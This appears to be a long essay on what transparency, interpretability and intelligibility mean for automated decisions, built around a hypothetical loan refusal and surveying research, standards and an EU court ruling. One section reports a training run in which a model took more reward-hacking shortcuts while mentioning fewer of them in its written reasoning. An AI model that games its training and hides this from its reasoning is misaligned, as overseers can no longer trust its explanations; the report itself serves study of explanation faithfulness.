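Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can judge interpretability by looking at a model. They call it a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Designers can change things that influence it, such as the number of features, the screen layout or whether users see the weights, and researchers can measure its effects, such as how well people predict the model's output or find its errors. They think users' behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the modeller's intuition, because in practice regulators, engineers and managers may need quite different things from the same model.

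Psychologists similarly infer a general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The signs of interpretability did not go together like this when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People could best predict what a simple model with visible weights would do, but they followed it no more closely, and seeing the weights made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. Someone who thinks interpretability is a single property could blame the poor error correction on something else, such as too much information on the screen. But a property that can increase without bringing the expected benefits is not much use for judging explanations. It seems better to say which ability a study measured. In the working sense of interpretability, that is the ability to work out what the model does, which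 may or may not help people catch errors.

### The mechanisms inside a network

The word has also become part of the name of a research field. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal mechanisms by which neural networks produce their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the practice of producing explanations that meet four conditions:

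- They are model-level, meaning that they explain the network and not the larger system around it. If a lender's network produces the score and a separate program compares it with 8, a model-level explanation covers Ana's 7 but not her refusal.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" fails this condition, because there is no aether.
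- They are causal-mechanistic, meaning that they go from cause to effect step by step without gaps. Citing the law that metals expand when heated is not enough, whereas describing how the atoms vibrate harder and move further apart is.
- They are falsifiable, so that evidence could show them to be wrong.

Such an explanation should also have what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. It has to predict not only the network's output but also the values at each layer, and these must closely match the values that actually occur there for a given range of inputs. For example, if the lender's program follows the original formula, it calculates 9 for Ana, then 5, then 7, whereas the rule about years needed calculates that she needs three years and is one year short. The rule gives the same result as the program for every applicant, so Erasmus and colleagues would accept it as an exact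 interpretation, but it does not describe the steps the program takes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks have an internal structure for researchers to find. They argue that a network's success on unseen cases would be a miracle unless the network had captured something of the real structure of the task. Researchers can therefore try to recover the network's own computation instead of inventing an explanation that happens to fit its outputs.

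Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say a network might depend on "alien concepts", which matter to its results but which humans cannot grasp even with help. If there were many of these, interpretability research "may be fundamentally flawed". They conjecture that people can understand everything important about such networks, or at least most of it, given good explanations and enough time. They do not argue that the conjecture is true, and call on others to formalise and prove it.

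### Results that only specialists can read

If researchers recover the mechanism of a lender's network but describe it in terms that only they can follow, the network is interpretable to them, and calling it interpretable without that qualification would be misleading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Readers need considerable background knowledge to understand even supposedly simple models. Broniatowski notes that readers of the charts from one model for pneumonia patients need to know what "hematocrit" means, and that only people with medical knowledge would see anything odd in the model's finding that asthma lowers the risk.

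Beisbart and Räz distinguish a subjective side of interpretability from an objective side. People care about different questions, but whether someone has properly answered a given question is a matter of fact. A researcher who can correctly work out what the network does with a second missed payment has that ability even if Ana does not.

Specialists' results can still be useful to Ana. An expert working for a regulator could establish that renting doesn't affect the network's output and tell her so, but she would have to take the expert's word for it. For her to work it out herself, someone would have to simplify the specialists' explanation.

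Beisbart and Räz describe a dilemma in simplifying an explanation. A fully accurate explanation of a large network may be too complicated to use, and one that people can use will be false in places. They suggest requiring explanations to be true, but accepting that people can gain understanding from simplified models if they know where those models are wrong. The lender's approximate formula could help Ana in this way. Taken at face value, it shows that she passed. If the lender also told her that the formula assumes three years in a job, she could subtract a point for the year she lacks and get the correct score of 7.

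### Differences of wording and differences of verdict

Some of these disputes are mostly about words. Erasmus and colleagues call the complete list of weights an explanation. Beisbart and Räz object, but both sides agree that people can't understand a network from such a list, and Beisbart and Räz write that the words are not what matters in the end. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count a full record of a network's calculations as an explanation, though typically not a good one. It doesn't matter to Ana whether the lender calls the formula an explanation, as Broniatowski would, or an interpretable model, because she can work out the same things from it either way.

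Other disagreements lead to different judgments of the letter the lender sends her. The table applies four of the accounts to four possible letters, assuming that the lender's program carries out the original formula step by step.

| What the lender sends Ana | Is it in understandable terms? (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Does it make a true explanation more understandable? (Erasmus and colleagues) | Does it help her to decide what to do? (Broniatowski) | Does it match the program's steps? (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) |
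|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula with her values | Yes, if she can do the arithmetic | It is the explanation to start from | Only once she has worked out what to change | Yes |
| The rule about years needed | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes | No |
| The approximate formula | Yes | Yes, approximately | No, it shows that she passed | No |
| "You were refused because you rent" | Yes | No, it is false | No, though it seems to | No |

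The latent-property view has no column because it gives no verdict until somebody has tried the letters out on people.

The accounts disagree most sharply about whether an explanation has to be true of the model, and in how much detail. If understandable terms were enough, the letter about renting would pass, which is a good reason to require more. It is less obvious that an explanation must also match the program's steps. Ana can work out any applicant's result as well from the rule about years needed as from the formula, so the two are equally interpretable to her in the working sense. But if the program had a fault that dropped fractions when it converted incomes, an engineer who used the rule to find the fault would look for a calculation of years that the program never makes.

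## What intelligibility means

The rule about years needed would help Ana much more than an engineer looking for a fault, because they have different uses for it. Intelligibility, in the working sense, depends on such differences. Designers of interactive systems arrived at a similar idea while working out how people could stay in control of systems that act on their behalf.

### Systems that act on what they infer

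In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) argued that context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, must be able to show people what they know, how they came to know it and what they are doing as a result. For example, such a system might detect several colleagues at a conference session, infer that they want to share notes, and publish everyone's notes to the group.

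Bellotti and Edwards reasoned that the right action often depends on things no sensor can detect. A system can record that an assistant works for a manager, but it can't sense how much the manager trusts the assistant. They had also found that many people were uncomfortable sharing their notes at all. Only the people involved can judge what should happen, and to do so they have to understand what the system is about to do and why.

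A thermostat meets this requirement. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature but can't determine whether the room is too hot for the person in it. A woman back from a jog may find her usual setting too warm, so she needs to be able to change it. The thermostat also displays the temperature it is set to maintain. If that setting looks reasonable and the room is still hot, she can conclude that something is broken. If someone hid the thermostat or removed its display, she would find it much harder to get the temperature she wanted, even if the air conditioner worked perfectly. She can do all this without knowing how compressors work, so a system can be intelligible to its user with very little transparency.

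Bellotti and Edwards wanted systems to consult people more when the user's intent is less clear. If there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system can act and let the user correct it. If there is significant doubt, it should ask for confirmation first, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. A lender that knew its payment records were often wrong could follow the same advice by asking Ana to confirm the missed payment before refusing her.

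Ana's formula meets only part of their requirement. With her values filled in, it shows what data the lender has and what the program did with them, but not where the data came from. If the missed payment is an error, she will probably need to know which company reported it.

Bellotti and Edwards also warned against separating the software that makes an inference from the software that acts on it, because the software that acts then can't explain the inference. The Austrian credit case involved a similar separation, but between two companies, the scoring company and the telephone operator.

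### Five questions about a refusal

Anind Dey and colleagues developed the software framework that Bellotti and Edwards criticised. Dey later worked with Brian Lim to turn the demand for intelligibility into five questions that users ask, and they compared answers to some of these questions in an experiment.

| Question | What the user wants to know | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| What? | What did the system do? | It gave her 7 points and refused the loan. |
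| Why? | Why did it do that? | She got 9 points for income, lost 4 for a missed payment and got 2 for her years in the job. Approval takes 8. |
| Why not? | Why didn't it do something else? | She was one point short of approval. Without the missed payment she would have had 11. |
| What if? | What would it do if something changed? | After a second missed payment she would have 3 points and be refused. |
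| How to? | How can I get the result I want? | Stay in the job for another year, with everything else unchanged. |

The answer to a "why not" question depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, give the example of a program that identifies a picture as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. The colour explains why the program did not choose a chickadee, but the wings and beak better explain why it did not choose a pair of denim trousers. Similarly, Ana may be comparing herself with a flatmate who was approved. If the flatmate has the same income and job history but never missed a payment, the missed payment explains the difference. If the flatmate also missed one but has been in the job for three years, the flatmate's extra year in the job explains it.

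Ana can still make a mistake by relying on a correct answer. Suppose the lender tells her that she would pass with an income of 34,000, and she takes a new job that pays that much. Her years in the job fall to zero, and her score becomes 10.2 − 4 + 0 = 6.2, which is lower than before. The lender's answer was correct only if nothing else changed. In a new job she would need to earn 40,000. No lender can anticipate every question of this kind, so it matters whether Ana can answer new ones herself.

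### Predicting the effect of a change

Weld and Bansal propose a test of that ability. A model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify how the model responds. This is a stricter standard for an explanation than the five questions, because the person has to produce the answer, but a weaker one than simulatability. Someone who knows only that a missed payment lowers a score by four points can predict the effect of another missed payment without being able to calculate anybody's score.

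For this reason, large linear models do better on Weld and Bansal's test than on Lipton's. Such a model might judge whether a piece of writing is positive or negative by adding up the weights of thousands of words. Nobody could do that calculation in their head, but a user can look up the weight of one word and see how leaving it out would change the result.

The formula lets Ana pass the prediction half of the test, since she can work out that the new job would lower her score. The statement about one more year does not, because it covers only one change. Whether she passes also depends on whether "output" means the score or the decision. A missed payment lowers everyone's score by four points, but an applicant with 12 points would still be approved and one with 11 would not. To predict the decision, Ana needs to know her own score and the pass mark as well as the weights.

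The other half of the test concerns control. In the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, a medical expert could set the weight for asthma to zero. Weld and Bansal also describe an interface in which users redraw the graph that relates a feature to the predicted risk. Ana can't make changes like these to the lender's model. Read literally, the test would mean that no applicant could find the model fully intelligible, which seems wrong because a person can understand a formula without being able to change it. Weld and Bansal had in mind users who control a system, as Bellotti and Edwards did. Ana needs a way to get someone else to correct or reconsider the decision.

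### Theories that scientists can use

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt defines intelligibility as the value scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. He and Dennis Dieks proposed a test for it, which de Jong and De Haro (2025) discuss in *Technological Understanding*. Under this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder.

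De Regt applies the test to nearly three centuries of physics and finds no single quality that always made theories intelligible, according to a review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Mechanical models and theories that people could visualise helped in some periods but not in others. De Regt and Dieks (2003) hold in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories pass the test can change over time. Intelligibility is a match between a theory and the skills, background knowledge and aims of the people who use it.

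This dependence on skills also applies when the explanation is for a layperson. Ana's skills differ from those of the lender's statisticians, so a description intelligible to them may not be intelligible to her. The test also separates cases that Weld and Bansal's test does not. With a table of 10,000 weights, a person could predict the effect of changing any one feature and still have no idea what sort of applicant the model favours.

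The emphasis on qualitative insight suits explanations of automated decisions less well. A scientist who can see which way a result will go can calculate the exact figure later. Ana missed approval by one point, and knowing that a longer time in a job helps doesn't tell her whether one more year is enough. De Jong and De Haro mention a broader definition by the philosopher Boon, which suits Ana's case better. Boon considers a theory intelligible if people can use it in reasoning to solve relevant problems.

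Scientists also want more from a theory than Ana may want from an explanation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary oracle whose predictions are always true and argues that scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they want to understand. The lender could give Ana a similar oracle, a web page that returned the correct score for any figures she typed in. She could use it to get a loan by trying changes until one passed, but it would help her much less if she wanted to argue that the lender had treated her unfairly.

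De Jong and De Haro extend de Regt's account from theories to technology. They define technological understanding as the ability to use an artefact to realise a practical aim. This definition fits the loan officer but not Ana, because she doesn't use the lender's system. It makes more sense to treat the explanation as the tool and ask whether she can use it to get a loan or correct a record. In an interview with Chiu, de Regt suggested a similar approach to science communication. Its working hypothesis is that understanding is a skill and that knowledge is more than facts to pass on.

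De Regt's notion is weaker than the working sense in one respect. He requires a scientific explanation to fit the evidence, but he treats this as separate from the intelligibility of the theory behind it. The statement that Ana was refused because she rents could therefore be intelligible in his sense, because she can see at once what would follow from it, but it isn't intelligible in the working sense, because it doesn't help her understand the lender's system. The review of de Regt's book questions whether even his two conditions together would exclude just-so stories, made up to fit a known fact. A post-hoc explanation of a single refusal raises the same worry.

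### Whether a formula is an intelligible explanation

The full judgment in the Austrian credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), shows that the scoring company gave the customer, CK, some information. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the operator had refused her because of poor credit.

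An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that the company owed her at least four things: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under EU law.

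The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in automatically using her personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The company must give her the relevant information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". It cannot meet this requirement merely by communicating "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the process is complex. For profiling of this kind, the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in the data used would have led to a different result.

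Before the ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the EU's data protection regulation gave people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed (*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, 2026). The regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which is part of the introductory text and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), not binding. The Court settled the dispute by holding that the binding provision on access to information gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

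Ana's formula might pass, because it is hardly complex and shows which data the lender used. The lender would be safer if it also explained the formula in words. The Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union thought a company may choose to disclose its algorithm if it adds information that lets the person understand the process. The Court's objection to "mere" communication is compatible with that view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises the ruling as excluding "a formula the person cannot use", which is closer to the working sense of intelligibility than the Court's own wording. Another applicant may be unable to use a formula that Ana can use.

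The statement about one more year may not satisfy the ruling, because it mentions only one of the lender's three features. The Court approved of telling people how changes in their data would affect the result, but it also required that they be able to understand which data the company used. A letter with one counterfactual for each feature would fit the ruling better.

The Court based its test on the purpose of an explanation, which is to let people express their point of view on a decision and contest it. Bellotti and Edwards wanted intelligible systems for a similar reason. But contesting a decision may require checking the explanation itself, so the Advocate General wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify that the result followed from the stated method and criteria. The Court did not set this condition, although it did require the scoring company to explain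 how it reached the real result and why that differed from the one it sent CK. For checking the personal data, the Court pointed to a separate part of the right of access.

CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but not necessarily to one she can verify. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much of it the person receives.

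### Whether intelligibility is only a feeling

CK could probably follow the statement about equal weighting easily. If that were enough to make it intelligible, intelligibility would be a poor criterion for judging explanations. The philosopher Carl Hempel kept such notions out of the theory of explanation for a similar reason. According to de Jong and De Haro, he wrote in 1965 that words like "comprehensible" refer to psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation and do not belong to the vocabulary of logic.

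Feelings of understanding are unreliable. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that the participants had systematically overestimated their understanding. Weld and Bansal report that people prefer a one-clause explanation to one with several clauses, even when the simpler one is less probable, and that giving an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. If a lender judged its letters by how clear they felt, leaving out true reasons could therefore make the letters seem better.

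Distinguishing two meanings of "pragmatic" answers Hempel. The word can mean subjective, or it can mean usable for a certain aim, and whether someone can use a thing for an aim is a matter of fact. De Jong and De Haro point out that standards of intelligibility may vary between groups of scientists while de Regt's test remains objective. Likewise, Ana and a statistician may get different results from the same test without either result being a matter of opinion.

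Speith and colleagues apply this idea to automated systems by defining understanding in terms of six groups of abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Ana might need to recognise that "missed payments: 1" is a record about her, assess whether it is correct, predict what a new job would do to her score, intervene by having the record changed, and explain the refusal to an adviser. She does not need to design a scoring system. The statement about renting does not meet this standard, however clear she finds it.

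This definition leaves open which abilities matter, and Speith and colleagues expect the choice to vary with the context. Zhou and Danks go further and distinguish different kinds of intelligibility for different users. A single success is also weak evidence of understanding. If the lender writes "wait a year", Ana can get her loan by waiting, without understanding anything about the system. To find out whether she understands it, someone has to ask her a question that the letter doesn't answer, such as whether she should take the new job.

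How an explanation feels still has practical effects. An applicant who is intimidated by a formula may stop reading before she learns anything, and one who wrongly thinks she has understood it won't ask for more explanation. The lender has good reason to care about both, but it can't tell from an applicant's satisfaction whether she could now spot a mistake in her records.

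## How the three notions are related

A lender can't tell from an applicant's satisfaction whether she has understood its system, so it might hope that openness will solve the problem. The reasoning is that if the workings are open, a person can work out what the system does, and that she then understands what she needs to. Some researchers build similar steps into their definitions. Others define the terms so that transparency includes the other two notions or is a special case of one of them.

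### Four ways of relating the terms

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, collected definitions from dictionaries and research papers and arranged the terms in a diagram of overlapping circles. Transparency is the widest notion, and intelligibility, interpretability and explainability are facets of it. Interpretability and explainability overlap only partly, because some models are interpretable without anyone explaining them. A system becomes intelligible through explanations or interpretations that take into account the user's type, background, goal and current mental model of how the system works.

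Transparency is so broad in the diagram partly because the dictionaries define "transparent" as "clear and easy to understand", which makes anything intelligible transparent almost by definition. In the working senses of the terms, intelligibility does not fall inside transparency, because someone can understand a thermostat well enough without seeing how the air conditioner works. The diagram also leaves out post-hoc interpretation, so it has no place for a formula that engineers fit to a large model's behaviour around Ana's case.

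Clinciu and Hastie expected that, at least in the near term, researchers would judge natural-language explanations by subjective measures of whether they improve a system's intelligibility, interpretability and transparency. Such ratings are a poor measure of transparency in the working sense, whatever they show about the other two. Ana can report that a letter seems to show how the lender's system works, but if she has only the letter, she can't compare it with the system.

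Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, make transparency a special case of interpretability, which in turn serves explainability. They write *L* for the learned algorithm, *R* for the training records, *F* for the features and *T* for the results to be learned. An interpretation *I* is a representation of the algorithm's logic, and the explanation *E* is the understanding that a user reaches by means of it:

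*E* = *I*(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*))

An interpretation is explicit if the intended user readily understands it, and faithful if its logic resembles the algorithm's. It is transparent only if it is both explicit and faithful. Rosenfeld and Richardson list six ways of producing interpretations. Only one, reading the logic directly from a model such as a small decision tree, gives transparency. The others, which include fitted approximations and typical past cases, make a system interpretable but not transparent.

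The equation has no term for the user, although Rosenfeld and Richardson write that two users will probably reach different explanations from the same interpretation. Their definition of transparency, however, depends on the user. If the lender sends its formula to Ana and to a neighbour who can't do the arithmetic, the formula is transparent only to Ana. In the working senses, the lender has been equally transparent to both, but the formula is interpretable only to Ana.

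*A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) comes closest to the lender's chain. It concerns robots that work in teams with people. A rescue robot is incomprehensible if it heads for the kitchen of a collapsed house without saying anything. If it announces "we should search through the kitchen", it has been transparent, and its human teammate can interpret what it is doing. If it adds that its sensors have detected two trapped people there, it has explained itself, and the teammate can understand it. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that transparency can make incomprehensible systems interpretable and that explainability can make interpretable systems understandable.

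Verhagen and colleagues also disagree with Rosenfeld and Richardson about terminology. They would use "understandability" for what Rosenfeld and Richardson call explainability, and "explainability" for what Rosenfeld and Richardson call interpretability.

Later work has not settled how the notions are related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are produced, finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, some hold that explainable models are interpretable but that interpretable models are not always explainable, and some use the words interchangeably. Zhong distinguishes the interpretability of a model from the interpretability of an explanation. The distinction is useful in the lender's case, where the statisticians may find the model easy to interpret while Ana cannot understand the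 letter about it.

### Official definitions

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework ties each term to a different question. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST measures transparency by how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. It uses "interpretability" in the sense that Broniatowski proposed.

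The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its relevant activities and decisions in an understandable way, and a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the people concerned. A lender that published a full description of its model but told nobody why it chose to penalise missed payments could therefore have a transparent system without being transparent itself. The standard defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. According to a note, this does not require arguing that the result was the best one.

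Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The lender would be the deployer if it had bought its scoring system from another company. Ana would have to rely on other provisions, such as the right of access in the Austrian credit case. The required level of transparency depends on whether deployers can interpret the output, so a supplier that handed over a mass of accurate but unusable detail would not comply.

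The table shows the nearest equivalents of the working senses. None of them is exact.

| Working sense | Clinciu and Hastie | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Verhagen and colleagues | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: the workings are open | Part of transparency | Part of faithfulness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Interpretability: a person can work out what the model does | Interpretability | Transparency | Interpretability, though the person may be wrong | No separate word |
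| Intelligibility: this person understands what she needs to | Intelligibility | Explainability | Understandability | Interpretability |

### From open workings to working out what the system does

The lender could post Ana a printout of its program. This would disclose the system's workings at the level of the code, but she could not tell what the system does with a missed payment unless she knew how to program.

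Size is also an obstacle, since even an expert can't keep a very large decision tree in mind. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that large trees are often more accurate than small ones, and that the same feature can appear in many places under different conditions. An expert could follow one applicant through such a tree, but could not easily tell how a missed payment affects results in general, because it might decide the result on one branch and make no difference on another.

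Someone could defend this step by adopting Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, under which a tree that nobody can follow is not transparent. The step is then true but no longer useful to the lender, because publishing the model would not be enough to make it transparent. The lender would also have to find out whether people can follow it, which it had hoped to avoid.

Verhagen and colleagues save the step differently, by not requiring the person to be right. In one of their examples, the robot discloses that it will save all children first. The teammate might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults, when the robot is actually following a norm that children are the most vulnerable. Verhagen and colleagues count this as interpretation because the teammate has given the disclosed goal a meaning. In the working sense, the disclosure has allowed the teammate to misread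 the robot.

The converse is false too, because a person may be able to predict everything a system does without being able to see how it works. The rule about years needed gives the right decision for every applicant but does not follow the program's steps. The lender could replace the program with a table that lists the decision for every combination of income, missed payments and years in a job. If the decisions stayed the same, Ana could still predict every one and would not notice the change.

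### From working it out to understanding what she needs

Suppose that Ana has never missed a payment, and that the lender sends her the formula without the values it used. She can work out any applicant's score. Her own comes to 9 − 0 + 2 = 11, well above the pass mark, yet the lender has refused her, so she can tell that something is wrong, but not what. The lender might have a false record of a missed payment, or might have wrongly recorded her income as 19,000, which would give her 5.7 + 2 = 7.7. Either mistake would explain the refusal. She can rule out a mistake about her job, because her income alone is worth 9 points, enough to pass. The formula is as interpretable as it could be, but she still doesn't understand the refusal well enough to have the record corrected.

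The missing values are only one example. To argue that the lender gives too much weight to missed payments, Ana would need to know how it arrived at four points. She couldn't learn that from the formula, however well she could use it.

A person can also understand what she needs without being able to work out much about the model. Suppose Ana worries only that the lender penalises tenants, and the lender truthfully writes, "our system holds no information about housing." She could not calculate a score from this, but she can now answer the questions that matter to her, including ones the letter doesn't mention, such as whether buying a flat or moving in with her parents would have changed the result.

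The next table compares seven explanations of why Ana was refused. Here, an explanation counts as transparent if it discloses the calculation or the code, and as interpretable if Ana can work out other applicants' results from it. The last three columns each cover intelligibility for a different goal.

| What the lender sends Ana | Are the workings open? | Can she work out other results? | Does she learn how to get a loan? | Can she find a false record? | Does she learn whether renting counted? |
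|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The formula with her values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The formula without her values | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her records are right | No | Yes |
| The rule about years needed, with her values | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "With one more year in your job you would have been approved" | Barely | No | Yes, in one way | No | No |
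| "Our system holds no information about housing" | Barely | No | No | No | Yes |
| "You were refused because you rent" | No | No | No | No | No, it misleads her |

These cases show that none of the three criteria guarantees another, but meeting one may usually make it easier to meet the next. An adviser who can read code could use the published program to write the rule about years needed for Ana, which would be much harder if the program were secret. Verhagen and colleagues suggest testing part of their own chain in a simulated rescue mission, to find out whether explanations give people more knowledge of a robot than disclosure does, and whether that knowledge makes the team work better. Zhong likewise calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question", which making a model's information visible does not settle.

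### Why none of them guarantees faithfulness

The statement about renting fails every test in the table because the working senses require an explanation to be true of the system, at least in its results. Many looser definitions do not require this. The statement is transparent if "transparent" means clear and easy to understand. It is also intelligible if that means "clear enough to be understood", one of the dictionary definitions that Clinciu and Hastie quote. It seems to be interpretable in Zhong's sense too, since Zhong calls an account interpretable to the extent that it gives an observer a meaningful understanding. Zhong notes that the definitions describe capacities and do not guarantee fidelity, which needs a separate evaluation.

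Treating transparency as disclosure has the same weakness. A lender can disclose an outdated description of its model, or a standard letter that nobody has checked against the program. Verhagen and colleagues include verifiability, but they define it as how far users can check that a system's elements "make sense and sound valid". If their rescue robot chose rooms in a fixed order and attached a suitable reason afterwards, its sentence about two trapped people would sound just as valid.

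Rosenfeld and Richardson address the problem more directly by including faithfulness in their definition of transparency. They do not require it of interpretations in general, and they distinguish both from justifications. A justification argues that a decision is correct and need not be connected to how the system made it. "Tenants default more often" would be a justification for refusing Ana. To reassure ordinary users, Rosenfeld and Richardson recommend giving them justifications as well as the logic behind decisions. This is risky unless the lender labels the two clearly, because an applicant who reads both in one letter will probably mistake the justification for the reason.

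Even in the working sense, an explanation can be interpretable without being wholly faithful, as the rule about years needed is.

### A model that mentioned fewer of its shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and people can read this text as an explanation of the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which training made such text less faithful. The training included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as the developers intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

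Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the decline.

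If the shortcuts also became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about shortcuts would have thought it was improving a lot while its behaviour was getting worse.

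The written reasoning was still informative, since even at the end of the run the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But the absence of a mention became weaker evidence that the model had not taken a shortcut. However clear the text was, a reader could not have detected the omissions from it alone. Google could measure them because it also examined the model's solutions.

This was one small run with an unusual fault, so the figures don't show how often other models leave shortcuts out of their explanations. But they do show that training can change how well readable text matches a model's behaviour. A company could do this deliberately by rewarding its system for reassuring explanations. If Ana's lender trained a text generator by penalising letters that provoked complaints, the generator might learn to stop mentioning missed payments while the model still counted them.

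### One vocabulary or a stated sense

Clinciu and Hastie wanted a standard terminology, partly because regulations and technical standards were beginning to require explainable systems. People who build such systems mostly want one too. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language technology, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked each person to define and distinguish "explainability" and "interpretability". Seven thought the words were interchangeable, and the others drew a clear distinction.

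Ten of the 15 interviewees took explainability to concern a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten took interpretability to concern the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and still said that explainability concerns outputs. Usage varied more among the researchers than among the practitioners. Most of the interviewees thought common definitions were important, especially for newcomers and for products that affect people's lives. Only 14 of the 94 experts whom Dhaini and colleagues contacted were interested in taking part, and the fifteenth came through a referral, so the sample can't show how common each usage is. The interviews did not cover "transparency" or "intelligibility".

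The majority's usage is almost the reverse of NIST's, which ties explainability to the mechanism and interpretability to the meaning of the output. If a lender ordered an "interpretable" system in NIST's sense, engineers who followed the majority's usage might deliver access to the model's internal workings when the lender wanted reports that its loan officers could act on. The best argument for a fixed vocabulary is that both sides could believe the system met the contract, so neither would have reason to ask what the other meant.

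Years of proposals for fixed vocabularies have added to the number of senses in use. Clinciu and Hastie, Rosenfeld and Richardson, and Verhagen and colleagues all tried to end the confusion, but their three schemes are incompatible. The words also appear in laws and standards that researchers cannot revise. A court has to give "transparent" and "intelligible" the meanings they have in data protection law, even if every engineer agrees on others.

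Stating the sense each time is clumsier, and it works only if writers do it and readers notice. It also exposes disagreements that a shared word can hide. Faithfulness was among the interviewees' most common requirements for a useful explanation, which one of them described as "that it actually reflects what the model does". A glossary that defined "interpretable" as "presented in understandable terms" would give everyone the same word but leave out that requirement.

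A fixed vocabulary makes sense where somebody has the authority to enforce it, as in a contract, a company or a single study. Elsewhere it seems better to describe the ability or information wanted. The lender could ask for a system that lets loan officers correctly work out how a second missed payment affects an applicant's score. Its engineers could then check whether they had delivered such a system without agreeing on a name for that property.

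## How the user's type, background and goals enter the judgement

A system could let loan officers, but not Ana, work out the effect of a second missed payment. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) takes up the suggestion that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is. The answer can depend on a person's role, knowledge or goals. These tend to go together. For example, the lender's developer builds the system, knows machine learning and wants to fix faults. But a statistician who is refused a loan has the same role as Ana and much of the developer's knowledge.

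### Lists of roles

Tomsett and colleagues list six roles. Creators own or build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records the system learned from, and examiners audit or investigate the system. If a clerk types in Ana's details and an officer refuses her, the clerk is an operator, the officer is an executor and Ana is a decision-subject.

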